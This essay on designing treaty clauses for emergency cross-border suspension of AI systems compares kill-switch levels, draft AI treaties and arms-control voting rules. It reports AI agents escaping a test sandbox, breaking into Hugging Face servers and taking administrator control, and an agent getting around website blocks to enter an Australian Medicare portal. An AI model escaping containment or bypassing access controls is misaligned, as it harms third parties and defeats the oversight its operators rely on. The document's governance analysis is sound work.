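# Designing Treaty Clauses for Emergency Suspension of AI Systems Across Borders

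## What a cross-border suspension clause is and what it would switch off

A cross-border suspension clause is a treaty provision that allows a state or an international body to halt an AI system in another state in an emergency. Suspension temporarily stops the system's operation, its training or its access to networks. The clause does not cover deleting the system or destroying the computers. No treaty in force contains such a clause, but some proposals for international agreements on AI would have states accept one. Arguments about how to write it therefore rest on these drafts and on analogies with older treaties on other subjects, whose drafters faced similar problems.

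A cross-border suspension clause is needed because AI systems often run in one place and act in another. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It may run on computers in one country while acting over the internet on computers in a second. If it does damage there, the second country's government may have no authority over the company, data center or computers running it. In June and July 2026, agents run by the American company OpenAI twice entered systems without permission, and one of those systems belonged to the Australian government.

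### The states involved and why permission matters

In a hypothetical case, a company headquartered in state A runs an AI agent in a data center in state B, and the agent is breaking into hospital systems in state C.

State C is the requesting state, which asks for the suspension, usually because it is suffering harm or faces a threat. State B is the host state because the computers running the agent are on its territory. An operator is a company or agency that runs the AI system or the data center and can technically stop it. The company from A is one operator, because it can halt its agent, and the owner of the data center in B is the other, because it can cut off the machines. State A has no special title, but its government can give the company orders.

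C can defend itself at home by blocking the agent's traffic, which may fail if the agent finds another way in, or by taking the hospitals offline, which hurts the patients. To stop the agent at its source, C needs an operator's help, and a telephone call should usually be enough to get it. A treaty clause is for the cases in which the call fails. The company may not believe C, or may not want to bear the cost of stopping. It may also have suffered a loss of control, meaning that the agent acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily regain it.

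C may not simply shut the system down itself. Since the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, international lawyers have started from the principle that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, usually because the other state has consented. C's police may not enter the data center in B, even with an order from C's courts. States disagree about how far this principle applies to operations carried out remotely over a network.

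In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualized images an hour of real people, including minors, without their consent. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) recounts that Indonesia and Malaysia banned the chatbot, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of the social network X. Acting alone, none of these countries could compel action elsewhere, and xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal. The closest thing to a rapid channel between countries was the round-the-clock contact network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which serves only law enforcement in countries that are parties to the convention. Grok is an imperfect precedent because xAI had full control of its system and chose how far to restrict it,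 so a clause written for loss of control might not have covered the case at all.

Advance consent would provide the legal basis for a suspension. State B agrees in the treaty, before any emergency, to measures that would otherwise need its permission each time. In an emergency, B's permission then depends only on whether the conditions it accepted are met. B is agreeing to the halt of systems it cannot yet name, perhaps at the request of a government it will by then dislike, but it can limit the kinds of system covered or the length of a halt. The treaty would also have to specify who carries out the order. B might require its own authorities to act on a valid request, or it might let an outside body instruct the data center directly, which is much more for a state to accept.

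### Where the switch sits

"Switching off" an AI system can mean anything from closing one session to cutting power to a building. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published in November by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the options by the level at which someone intervenes. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. Interventions at each level can be precise or blunt. Five levels matter for a treaty.

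| Level | Who can act | Precise use | Blunt use |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | The developer, or the business that deployed the agent | End one session or one agent | Stop everything on a company's account |
| Model access | The developer | Cut off one customer | Withdraw the model from everyone |
| Chip | The data center's owner; under some proposals, whoever issues a license for the chip | Disconnect one chip | Lock every chip that depends on the same license |
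| Data center | The data center's owner | Cut off the machines one customer rents | Cut power to the building, including other customers' work |
| Network | Internet providers and other network operators | Block one address | Sever links between many addresses, with all their other traffic |

Account-level switches already exist as products. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce-owned MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It works by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

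Suspending access to a model can cut off more users than the order targets. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The commentator adakonig, in *The Wrong Lever*, says the shutdown lasted nineteen days.

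A host state has the most control at the level of the data center. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) likewise gives data center controls its highest grade for technological readiness, meaning that they face no technical hurdles.

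Controls built into the chips got the lowest grade, which is for technology without even a working prototype, though the proposals are several years old. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) criticized a scheme that would require data centers to renew license keys periodically to keep their chips unlocked. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a signal that each chip must receive every minute to keep working. Such a chip would change the politics of a suspension clause, because whoever sends the signal could stop a machine in B without any action by people in B, but a treaty drafted now has to work without this technology.

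In the hospital case, the least disruptive switch is the company's own, which is in A and halts only the one agent. The government of B can reach the data center, and if the owner knows which machines the company rents, B can have those machines cut off without affecting other customers. If the owner does not know, or the agent has spread to other machines, B would have to shut down the whole building. A clause that works only through the host state may therefore cause more disruption than the operator's switch would, so a careful draft would bind A as well as B.

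Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone ordering a shutdown has to find out: where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. These are practical questions within one country, but when the shutdown crosses a border, each question needs someone with a duty to answer it.

Some systems cannot be reliably switched off. Vermeer is optimistic about local cut-offs, but he assumes that defenders know where the system is running, and he calls a global cut-off "almost impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Models with public weights (the numbers that make up a trained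 model) pose a related problem, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and the developer cannot withdraw it. If an agent has copies in B and nine other countries, B's consent would help stop only the copies in B, and would help less if the copies move.

### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests with some safeguards off, in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents reached the internet on July 8. Some of the test's tasks may have had no known solution, and the agents went looking for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, without anyone instructing them to, they ran code on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level control over part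 of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, after an alarm about other activity inside its own network. By then the threat was long contained and the FBI already knew of it, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face had no way to switch off the agents. It closed the routes they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its credentials, and it found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports.

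OpenAI then expanded its own shutdown in stages. On July 20 it stopped the tests and cut the sandboxes' outbound connections. By July 23 it had reported that all work on that family of models was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. On July 25 it ended all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. Another version from the same family turned up later, and OpenAI shut it down on July 29.

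Both companies are American, so no second state had a claim to make unless the servers under attack were abroad. But suppose that Hugging Face had been in state C. From July 11 to July 20, C would have known that something was wrong but could not have used a suspension clause, because it would not have known whom to ask. By the time it knew, the operator was already acting. C could still have used the clause to ask for the whole model family to be stopped on July 20 instead of July 23, and for outside confirmation that every copy was down. The leftover copy of July 29 suggests that confirmation is the harder request to meet. Such a halt would also have been less disruptive than the June order to Anthropic, since the main model was a research prototype with no customers.

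OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the tests. On June 27 its staff traced an alert to the same kind of test, but the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop it. After an outage on July 4, the company took the compromised service offline, repaired it, and resumed the tests on July 7. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand what this meant. A foreign government could not have acted on these signs, because the company itself had misread them.

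The Medicare incident came earlier and took much longer to surface. At a *Press conference* (2026) in New York on September 24, Australia's Prime Minister said that OpenAI's researchers had used an internal model on June 18 to look into public spending on medicines. When websites blocked its requests, the agent got around the blocks and into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote some files to the server. The government believed that the agent had not accessed any personal information.

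Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing past agent runs. It emailed the Australian agency in charge on September 10, 84 days after the breach, using an inbox for tips from the public. The agency took almost 36 hours to begin dealing with the email, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion themselves. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

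By September there was nothing left to suspend, since OpenAI had found no evidence that its model still had access to the portal. Australia could at most have demanded a halt to similar research runs until OpenAI had fixed the problem. That demand would have had some basis, because OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that its models accessed more than one Australian government website without authorization in June. Drafters would have to decide whether a clause should allow suspension to prevent a repeat when no harm is under way.

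A duty to report would have helped Australia more. Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border. If that period had started on August 12, Canberra would have learned of the incident about four weeks sooner. The duty would not have helped during the eight weeks before that date, because nobody knew about the incident yet.

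### The choices in every draft

A gap in governments' legal powers did not prolong either incident. The hospital case is different because the break-in is still going on, and we can assume that C has traced it to the data center in B, where the operators have not stopped it. A clause for that situation has to settle five things.

1. The trigger: which facts C must show before anyone can use the power, and how strong the proof must be while the attack is still running.
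2. The decider: whether an international body, C itself or B judges that C has shown them.
3. The timer: how long B has to respond. Under a default-consent timer, B's silence counts as permission once a set period has passed. With a period of one day, an inbox like the one in Australia would have given consent before anybody read the request.
4. Reversal: when the halt ends, who can end it sooner, and who checks afterwards that the grounds were good.
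5. Liability: who pays for a wrongful suspension, one made without the required grounds or one that went wider or lasted longer than the grounds allowed. The company in A and the other customers of the data center in B could both have losses to claim.

The second choice shapes the others most. If B keeps the decision, a timer is C's main protection against delay. If C decides alone, B will want a demanding trigger and a promise of compensation before it signs. An international body would need the trust of both B and C, and would have to decide quickly enough to make a difference to a hospital.

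## The case for letting an international body decide

When C tells B that a machine in B is breaking into C's hospitals, B has little evidence beyond C's word. C's evidence is its own network logs, which B cannot easily check and C may not want to hand over in full. B would rather keep its data center open, and A would rather protect its company. The main reason to let an international body decide is that all three governments have a stake in the answer.

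### What a common body could offer

A standing international body could compare C's logs with the data center's records and the company's own account of what the agent was doing. Its staff would, at least on paper, be independent of all three governments. *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention is one attempt to secure this independence. The convention has been in force since 1997 and bans chemical weapons. The OPCW, a permanent organization in The Hague, checks that states comply. Its staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. A body that handles many requests can also treat similar cases alike, whereas B, acting alone, might respond faster to an ally than to a rival.

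An international body could help weak states both when they request a suspension and when they receive a request. Without one, a small state can do little to make a great power suspend an AI system. A great power, however, can threaten a small state with tariffs until it shuts down a data center on thin evidence. An international body would hold both requests to the same standard, provided that the great powers do not control it.

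A halt ordered by such a body would also look less like an attack. If C cuts off the machines remotely, or forces B to do it, B's government may treat this as sabotage, especially if the same building serves its ministries. B can more easily defend an order that comes from a body it helped set up and rests on grounds it accepted in advance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) makes a similar argument about inspections, which is that having an international institution carry them out may reduce suspicion and the risk of conflict between states. This applies only partly to suspensions, because a halt burdens the host state more than an inspection does.

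### How two drafts would work

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a network of AI safety institutes would decide through a four-step procedure. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set them up.

1. The institutes set a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training. Models above it come under the treaty, ideally including military ones.
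2. Institutes or other public bodies test each of these models during development, with access to its inner workings.
3. The institutes have to be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use.
4. If they find that it does, the states that have joined the treaty must ensure that its development pauses.

The institutes make the finding but cannot pause a system themselves, because the proposal gives states ultimate responsibility for enforcement, including any pause. The proposal also has no voting rule for when the American institute finds a risk acceptable and the Japanese institute does not.

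This design partly answers the objection that an international body would lack technical staff, because the institutes already exist and the American and British ones have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Scholefield and colleagues say that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, and when they wrote, China had no official institute, only five institutions that together did similar work. They also report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. In a dispute about an American model, the network would then depend heavily on an American government agency, which would be less independent than the OPCW's staff are supposed to be.

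Testing a model is different from tracing a break-in. The British institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, but that matters less for an emergency suspension, where someone has to establish that a particular system is doing harm and where it is running. In July, it took until the 20th to work out whose agents had entered Hugging Face, and tests of the model's abilities alone would not have answered that question.

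The second draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization that wants states to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a complete treaty text with commentary.

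Article III creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. The Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints and can recall. Its divisions track chips, verify their use and control research, so the draft at least provides for expert staff. Either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

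Article IV applies these powers to training. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 basic arithmetic operations and requires permission for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The state first reports the run to the technical body, together with the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve it in writing. While the run continues, the technical body can monitor it and request copies of the partly trained model. If the body sees worrying capabilities or behavior, it can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it considers continuing safe.

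Either power can therefore prevent a run by withholding approval before it begins, but either can also keep a run going by vetoing the technical body's order to pause it. This makes the draft much weaker at stopping runs than at preventing them, which is a serious defect in a model for an emergency clause.

Articles X and XI cover suspected cheating. If the Council has credible information, it can call a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host state must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another member state may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend forcible measures under Article XII. Each of these steps needs the agreement of both the United States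 and China.

### Stopping training and stopping a running system

Both drafts aim to stop dangerous models before they are finished, but the agent in the hospital case is a finished model in use. Engineers call this stage inference, as opposed to training. Scher and colleagues say that their framework focuses on training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

Under MIRI's draft, C would have trouble finding a power that fits its case. The pause order in Article IV applies to training runs, and this case involves none. Inspectors might visit the data center in B, confirm that its chips were only running an existing model, and find no violation, because the draft allows that use. If the agent needed only a few chips, they might never visit, since the draft leaves clusters below the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, largely unmonitored. Article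 XI would let the Council restrict B's AI activities after a violation, but the draft defines dangerous activities as those that raise the risk of superintelligence, and breaking into a hospital does not obviously raise that risk.

Article VII comes closest to covering this case. Operators must power chips down when the technical body cannot be sure enough that nobody is using them for banned work, and the draft allows for remote controls that would let the Council disable the chips itself. Such a control would stop the agent, but the legal ground for using it is a failure of verification. C's complaint is about harm, but B could answer it by proving that no training was going on.

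The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a similar limit, because a finding of unacceptable risk obliges states to pause a model's development. The institutes could well make that finding after an attack on hospitals. The company would then have to stop work on the model, but the copy in B might keep running.

The treaty would fit the Hugging Face incident better. OpenAI was still testing the models involved, so a pause in development could have covered them from July 20. MIRI's draft would have applied much earlier, because its ban starts slightly below the scale of models that were near the frontier in August 2025. OpenAI could hardly have trained its 2026 prototype lawfully under that ban.

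A drafter could keep either set of organs and widen the power to cover any AI system in operation, with serious cross-border harm as the ground for using it. This may be less invasive than MIRI's warning suggests. To halt one system after a complaint, the body would need to examine only the machines named in the complaint, rather than constantly monitor all inference in every large data center for secret dangerous work. It would still depend on the host state or an operator to cut those machines off, unless states installed the remote controls that MIRI has in mind.

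### How the voting rule settles the outcome

Two older treaties show how much a body's voting rules matter. Both allow short-notice inspections on the territory of a state that another state has accused of cheating. A state consents to these inspections when it joins and cannot refuse a particular one.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state may request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The head of the OPCW checks that the request contains the required information and starts preparations. The Executive Council receives the request at the same time, but its discussions may not delay the inspection. It can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. This is a reverse vote, in which a measure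 goes ahead unless a set majority votes to stop it. The 1974 agreement on sharing oil in a shortage also uses one.

The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both have seats, 31 of the other 39 members must object to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if at least nine of them don't.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 does the opposite. Its Executive Council has 51 members, according to the treaty text attached to Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998). An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favor within 96 hours, according to the copy held by the Federation of American Scientists. If 22 members vote against or abstain, the inspection cannot take place. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion but not the vote, according to the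 version published by the treaty's organization, the CTBTO. If both have seats, 20 of the remaining 49 members can stop the inspection by withholding support.

Once a test-ban inspection has begun, it continues by default. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and their work goes on unless at least 26 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote within 72 hours to end it. No state has tried these rules, because the treaty has never entered into force.

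| Measure | If members do nothing | Council members | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | It goes ahead | 41 | 31 votes against |
| Test ban: start of an inspection | It does not start | 51 | 22 members withholding support |
| Test ban: continuing an inspection | It continues | 51 | 26 votes against |
| MIRI: challenge inspection | It does not start | 2 | 1 member withholding support |
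| MIRI: order to pause training | It stands | 2 | 1 veto |

Suppose that a council of 41 receives C's request to suspend the agent in B. Eight members support it, 13 object, and 20 would rather stay out of it. Under the reverse vote, the suspension goes ahead because blocking it would take 31 objections. Under the test-ban treaty's proportion, it fails because C would need 25 votes and has eight. The outcome depends on which side the rule assigns the 20 silent members to, and many governments will want to be silent in a dispute between two distant countries.

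The reverse vote is good for C, but it weakens the claim that the body weighs evidence impartially. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Council members have half a day to filter out abusive requests, and they don't decide whether the accuser is probably right. In effect the accusing state decides, subject to that check. The test-ban procedure comes closer to a judgment. The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself, and the Council sees its explanation and data from a worldwide network of monitoring stations before voting. This takes up to four days, which is far too long for a hospital whose systems are failing.

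The objection that international bodies are slow is thus partly an objection to one way of organizing them. A suspension clause could let the head of a technical body order a narrow halt within hours and have the council vote afterwards on whether to continue it. Scher and colleagues use this sequence for changes to training thresholds. Their Director-General can change the thresholds at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The drawback of such a clause is that one official could switch off part of a country's computing, perhaps on the first day of a crisis and with incomplete evidence.

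A different objection to MIRI's two-member Council is that the state at fault could protect itself. If the company in A is American, the United States can block an inspection, a finding of violation and a pause order. The draft has no rule that excludes an interested state from the vote. Adding one would not help much, because China alone would then decide whether to halt an American system, and neither country is likely to accept that from the other. Recusal works in a council of 41 because plenty of members remain, so a drafter who wants a recusal rule has to enlarge the Council first.

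The small Council also leaves other states exposed. If B and C are both outside it, B has no vote on the shutdown of its own data center, and C gets help only if two rivals agree to give it. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it reflects who has power over AI and that having few deciders keeps the agreement responsive. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the two countries may remain the only members. They may not join on other terms, but this arrangement gives up most of the protection for weak states that makes an international body attractive. The chemical weapons Council spreads its 41 seats over all regions, and no member has a veto. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, the elected members rotate every two years.

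### A power that states have not used

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the nearly thirty years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, despite many accusations of violations. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States of violating the convention at its Guantanamo Bay base. Officials and outside analysts have warned that if nobody exercises the right to request these inspections, it will lose its credibility and therefore its power to deter cheating.

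The usual explanations for states' reluctance to request inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are political. An accuser must submit the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how its intelligence services obtained it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused can claim to be innocent. After an inspection, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one, and may consider making it pay some of the cost. The accused may also respond with a request of its own. The Convention also lets states make a quieter request for clarification instead, which the other state must answer within ten days.

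Some of these reasons would matter less to C's government, which wants the attack to stop and would get much of its evidence from its own hospitals. Tracing the agent to B might still depend on secret sources, and C might still hesitate to accuse a powerful neighbor. But a government with patients at risk has a stronger motive to file a request than one that suspects a hidden stockpile.

Syria, a party to the convention, is a more troubling case for this view. After a chemical attack in Douma on April 7, 2018, a coalition led by the United States launched airstrikes on April 14. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. The coalition could have used an international body whose voting rule strongly favored the accuser, but it chose to act alone.

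## The case for letting the threatened state act

The main argument for giving the suspension power to the threatened state is that governments that feel threatened often act without waiting for an international body, as the coalition did in Syria. If C is going to act against the agent in its hospitals anyway, a treaty can at least settle in advance what C may do, on what evidence and for how long.

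C also has the best evidence of the harm, so it is well placed to prove that there is an emergency. Its hospitals hold the logs, its doctors know which systems have failed, and it can tell quickly whether a halt has worked. It has the strongest motive too, because its own patients are at risk. But C knows less about the source of the attack, so it may not know which machine to stop. In July, Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but it was OpenAI that worked out whose agents were responsible. Australia did not notice the June intrusion.

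Committees are slow even when they have short deadlines. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the accuser can take the matter to the Executive Council. The agents at Hugging Face finished in about three days, less than the time allowed for the explanation alone. Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough that states will wait for a ruling before acting alone, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

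### Three strengths of the power

A treaty could let C act in three ways.

1. C orders the foreign operator to halt the system, and the operator's own staff carry out the order.
2. C requires the host state to act, and B's authorities must enforce the halt without first deciding whether C is right.
3. C acts on the foreign system itself, by disabling it remotely or, at the extreme, by force.

C decides in every case that the grounds exist. The cases differ in who switches the system off, and therefore in who has a chance to notice a mistake before it stops.

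Requiring B to act keeps foreign officials off B's territory and lets B choose the narrowest suspension that will work. Both AI drafts oblige host states to act on the findings of a common body, so a drafter could attach the same duty to a request from C. But B may stall. C could then complain of a breach, but its hospitals would still be under attack. Some ship-boarding agreements deal with stalling by treating a state's silence as permission.

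### Ordering a foreign operator directly

Inside the European Union, one country's authorities can already give binding orders to a company in another. *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) covers terrorist content online, such as videos that incite attacks or instructions for making explosives. If Spanish officials find such a video on a platform based in Ireland, they can issue a binding order to that platform.

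1. If Spain has never sent this platform an order, it explains the procedure and deadlines at least 12 hours ahead, except in an emergency.
2. Spain sends the order to the platform's contact point, with its reasons, the exact web address, a time-stamped electronic signature and information about appeals. It sends a copy to the Irish authority at the same time.
3. The platform has one hour from receipt to remove the video or block it throughout the EU. If technical problems or obvious errors in the order prevent this, it tells Spain, and the hour starts once someone has resolved the problem.
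4. The Irish authority has 72 hours to check whether the order seriously or manifestly violates the regulation or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The platform, or the user who posted the video, can demand a check within 48 hours, and Ireland must then decide within 72 hours of the request.
5. If Ireland finds such a violation, the order loses its legal effect and the platform must restore the video immediately.

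The platform can challenge the order in the Spanish courts, and it has to keep the removed video for six months so that it can put it back. A platform that persistently misses the one-hour deadline faces fines of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, but Ireland imposes them, because the platform is based there. Spain's order is effective because Ireland can penalise platforms that don't comply. In the hospital case, A and B would likewise have to pass laws making C's orders binding on companies in their territory. This kind of clause lets C act in an emergency without waiting for B's decision, but it still relies on B's legal system.

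National authorities have increasingly used the power. They had sent at least 349 orders by the end of 2023, according to the European Commission's first report on the regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)64* (2024). The Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026) put the total at 2,032 by December 2025. Authorities sent more than 3,400 between July 2023 and October 2026, according to the Commission's latest evaluation, from November 2026, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). As of April 2025, platforms had removed the content in 92% of cases.

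Authorities made far more use of referrals, requests that a platform may refuse, and sent almost 190,000 over the same period. In Germany, the federal police usually send a referral first and an order only if the content stays up. Their orders fell from 482 in 2024 to 245 in 2025 because platforms were removing more content after referrals, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026). Heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports that 203 of those 245 orders went to providers outside Germany and that providers failed to carry out only 0.8% of the total. A suspension clause might work similarly, with the telephone call settling most cases and C keeping the binding order in reserve.

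Some early problems were mundane. When Spain issued the first two orders in April 2023, to Telegram and the Internet Archive, neither had a legal representative in the EU, so there was no home authority to receive a copy. Both still removed the content within an hour. Meta took orders through a web form that couldn't copy in the home authority, according to EU Monitor. A suspension treaty would need to require every operator to staff a contact point around the clock, or C's order could end up in an inbox like the one that received OpenAI's email to Australia.

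The home authority's power to annul orders is the main protection against abuse, and nobody knows whether it works. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed officials who issue or check cross-border orders, and none knew of one that a home authority had annulled. FRA's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) also found no court challenges by the end of 2024. Perhaps the orders were sound, but some officials barely check them. One admitted not always opening the file, because "it's a matter of trust between states in Europe", and suggested that an order from China or Russia might be different. A suspension treaty would need members like China and Russia, so its host states would probably examine every order closely, and they would annul some.

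An order to remove a video is also easier to obey than an order to halt a computing service. The video has an exact address, removing it affects little else, and the official who reviews the order can watch it. An AI agent may run on many machines that other customers share, and nobody can tell by looking at a server whether the agent is attacking a hospital. The European Union regulation also excludes much of the internet's infrastructure, including cloud services that serve the person posting the content only indirectly. The regulation's good record is therefore weak evidence that similar orders to data centers would work.

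Undoing a halt is also harder. A platform can restore a video from its stored copy, although some of FRA's interviewees said that a political statement may no longer be relevant by then and that restoring a livestream is meaningless. Most computing services are more like the livestream. B's data center can switch its machines back on, but its customers cannot recover the three days of business they lost while B reviewed the order.

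The European model therefore suits the company in A better than the data center in B. Ending one agent's session causes little disruption, and the company can start a new one if C was wrong. For an order that would shut down a whole building, a drafter should either shorten the home authority's review to well under 72 hours or require that authority's approval before the order takes effect.

### Acting on the foreign system

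Article XII of MIRI's draft contains the strongest version of the power. It lets any member state take "Protective Actions" to stop a project to build or deploy superintelligence. These go well beyond suspension and include, under paragraph 3, cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy hardware. The article wouldn't help C either, since an agent that breaks into hospitals is not a superintelligence project. But its conditions for acting inside another country are detailed, and many could go into a suspension clause.

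Paragraph 1 supplies the legal basis by declaring the development of superintelligence anywhere a threat to every member and invoking the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, including pre-emptive action. States have long disagreed about whether Article 51 permits force before an armed attack has occurred. By signing, members would accept the broader reading, at least for this threat.

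Paragraph 2 sets out the main tests. The acting state needs "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out such a project in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The draft does not define the phrase, and the state does not have to show its evidence to anyone before acting. Its action must also be necessary and proportionate. If superintelligence threatens everyone's life, as the draft says, almost any strike will look proportionate. In the hospital case the test would be harder to meet, because C would have to weigh its patients against the other customers of B's data center.

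Under the draft, Protective Actions should be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Given the emphasis in paragraph 1 on how fast these threats could develop, a government could call nearly any case time-sensitive. An emergency suspension clause would have the same problem every time C used it. A better last-resort rule for such a clause would require something C can do in an emergency, such as calling the operator and B's contact point before touching the machines.

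Paragraphs 4 and 5 limit how the threatened state may act and for what purpose. It must minimize harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military aims.

Paragraph 6 requires the state to publish a statement when it acts, or as soon as security permits. The statement must give the purpose of the action, the activities and assets targeted, and the conditions for stopping, and it must commit the state to honoring those conditions. In a suspension clause, this would let B check C's later conduct against the statement. If C says that it is cutting off 40 machines until the break-in ends, and 400 are still down a week after it ended, everyone can see that C has broken its commitment.

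Paragraph 7 requires the action to end without delay if the coalition certifies that the dangerous activities have ceased, if the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips or other assets, or if the acting state concludes that the threat has passed. The draft does not specify which body issues the certificate. If the Technical Body does, the United States or China could veto a certificate that would end its own operation.

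The review in paragraph 9 has a similar flaw. The Executive Council examines every Protective Action afterwards and can impose sanctions or other penalties if the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. Because the Council acts by consensus, either of its two members could block a finding against itself. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, handled this better. Its Council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states. It decided by majority, so a great power could have been outvoted, and it reported its reviews to all the parties.

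### The promise not to retaliate

In paragraph 8, members promise not to treat another member's measured Protective Action as a provocation, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action meeting the article's requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for using force.

The promise works as advance consent, although the draft does not use the term. Without it, if C disabled machines in B, B could call this a violation of its sovereignty and respond with countermeasures. By signing, B gives up that complaint for a defined class of actions before it knows who will carry them out or why. The other paragraphs limit this consent, so B can still complain if C targets the wrong machines or continues after the threat has gone. B cannot revoke its consent on the day of the crisis, because MIRI requires twelve months' notice to leave the agreement.

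Article XII allows more than states have consented to. It permits action against states that have not joined, and those states have promised nothing. Even among members, the promise applies only if the action met the requirements, and the two governments are likely to dispute that while the action is under way. The Council reviews the question only afterwards.

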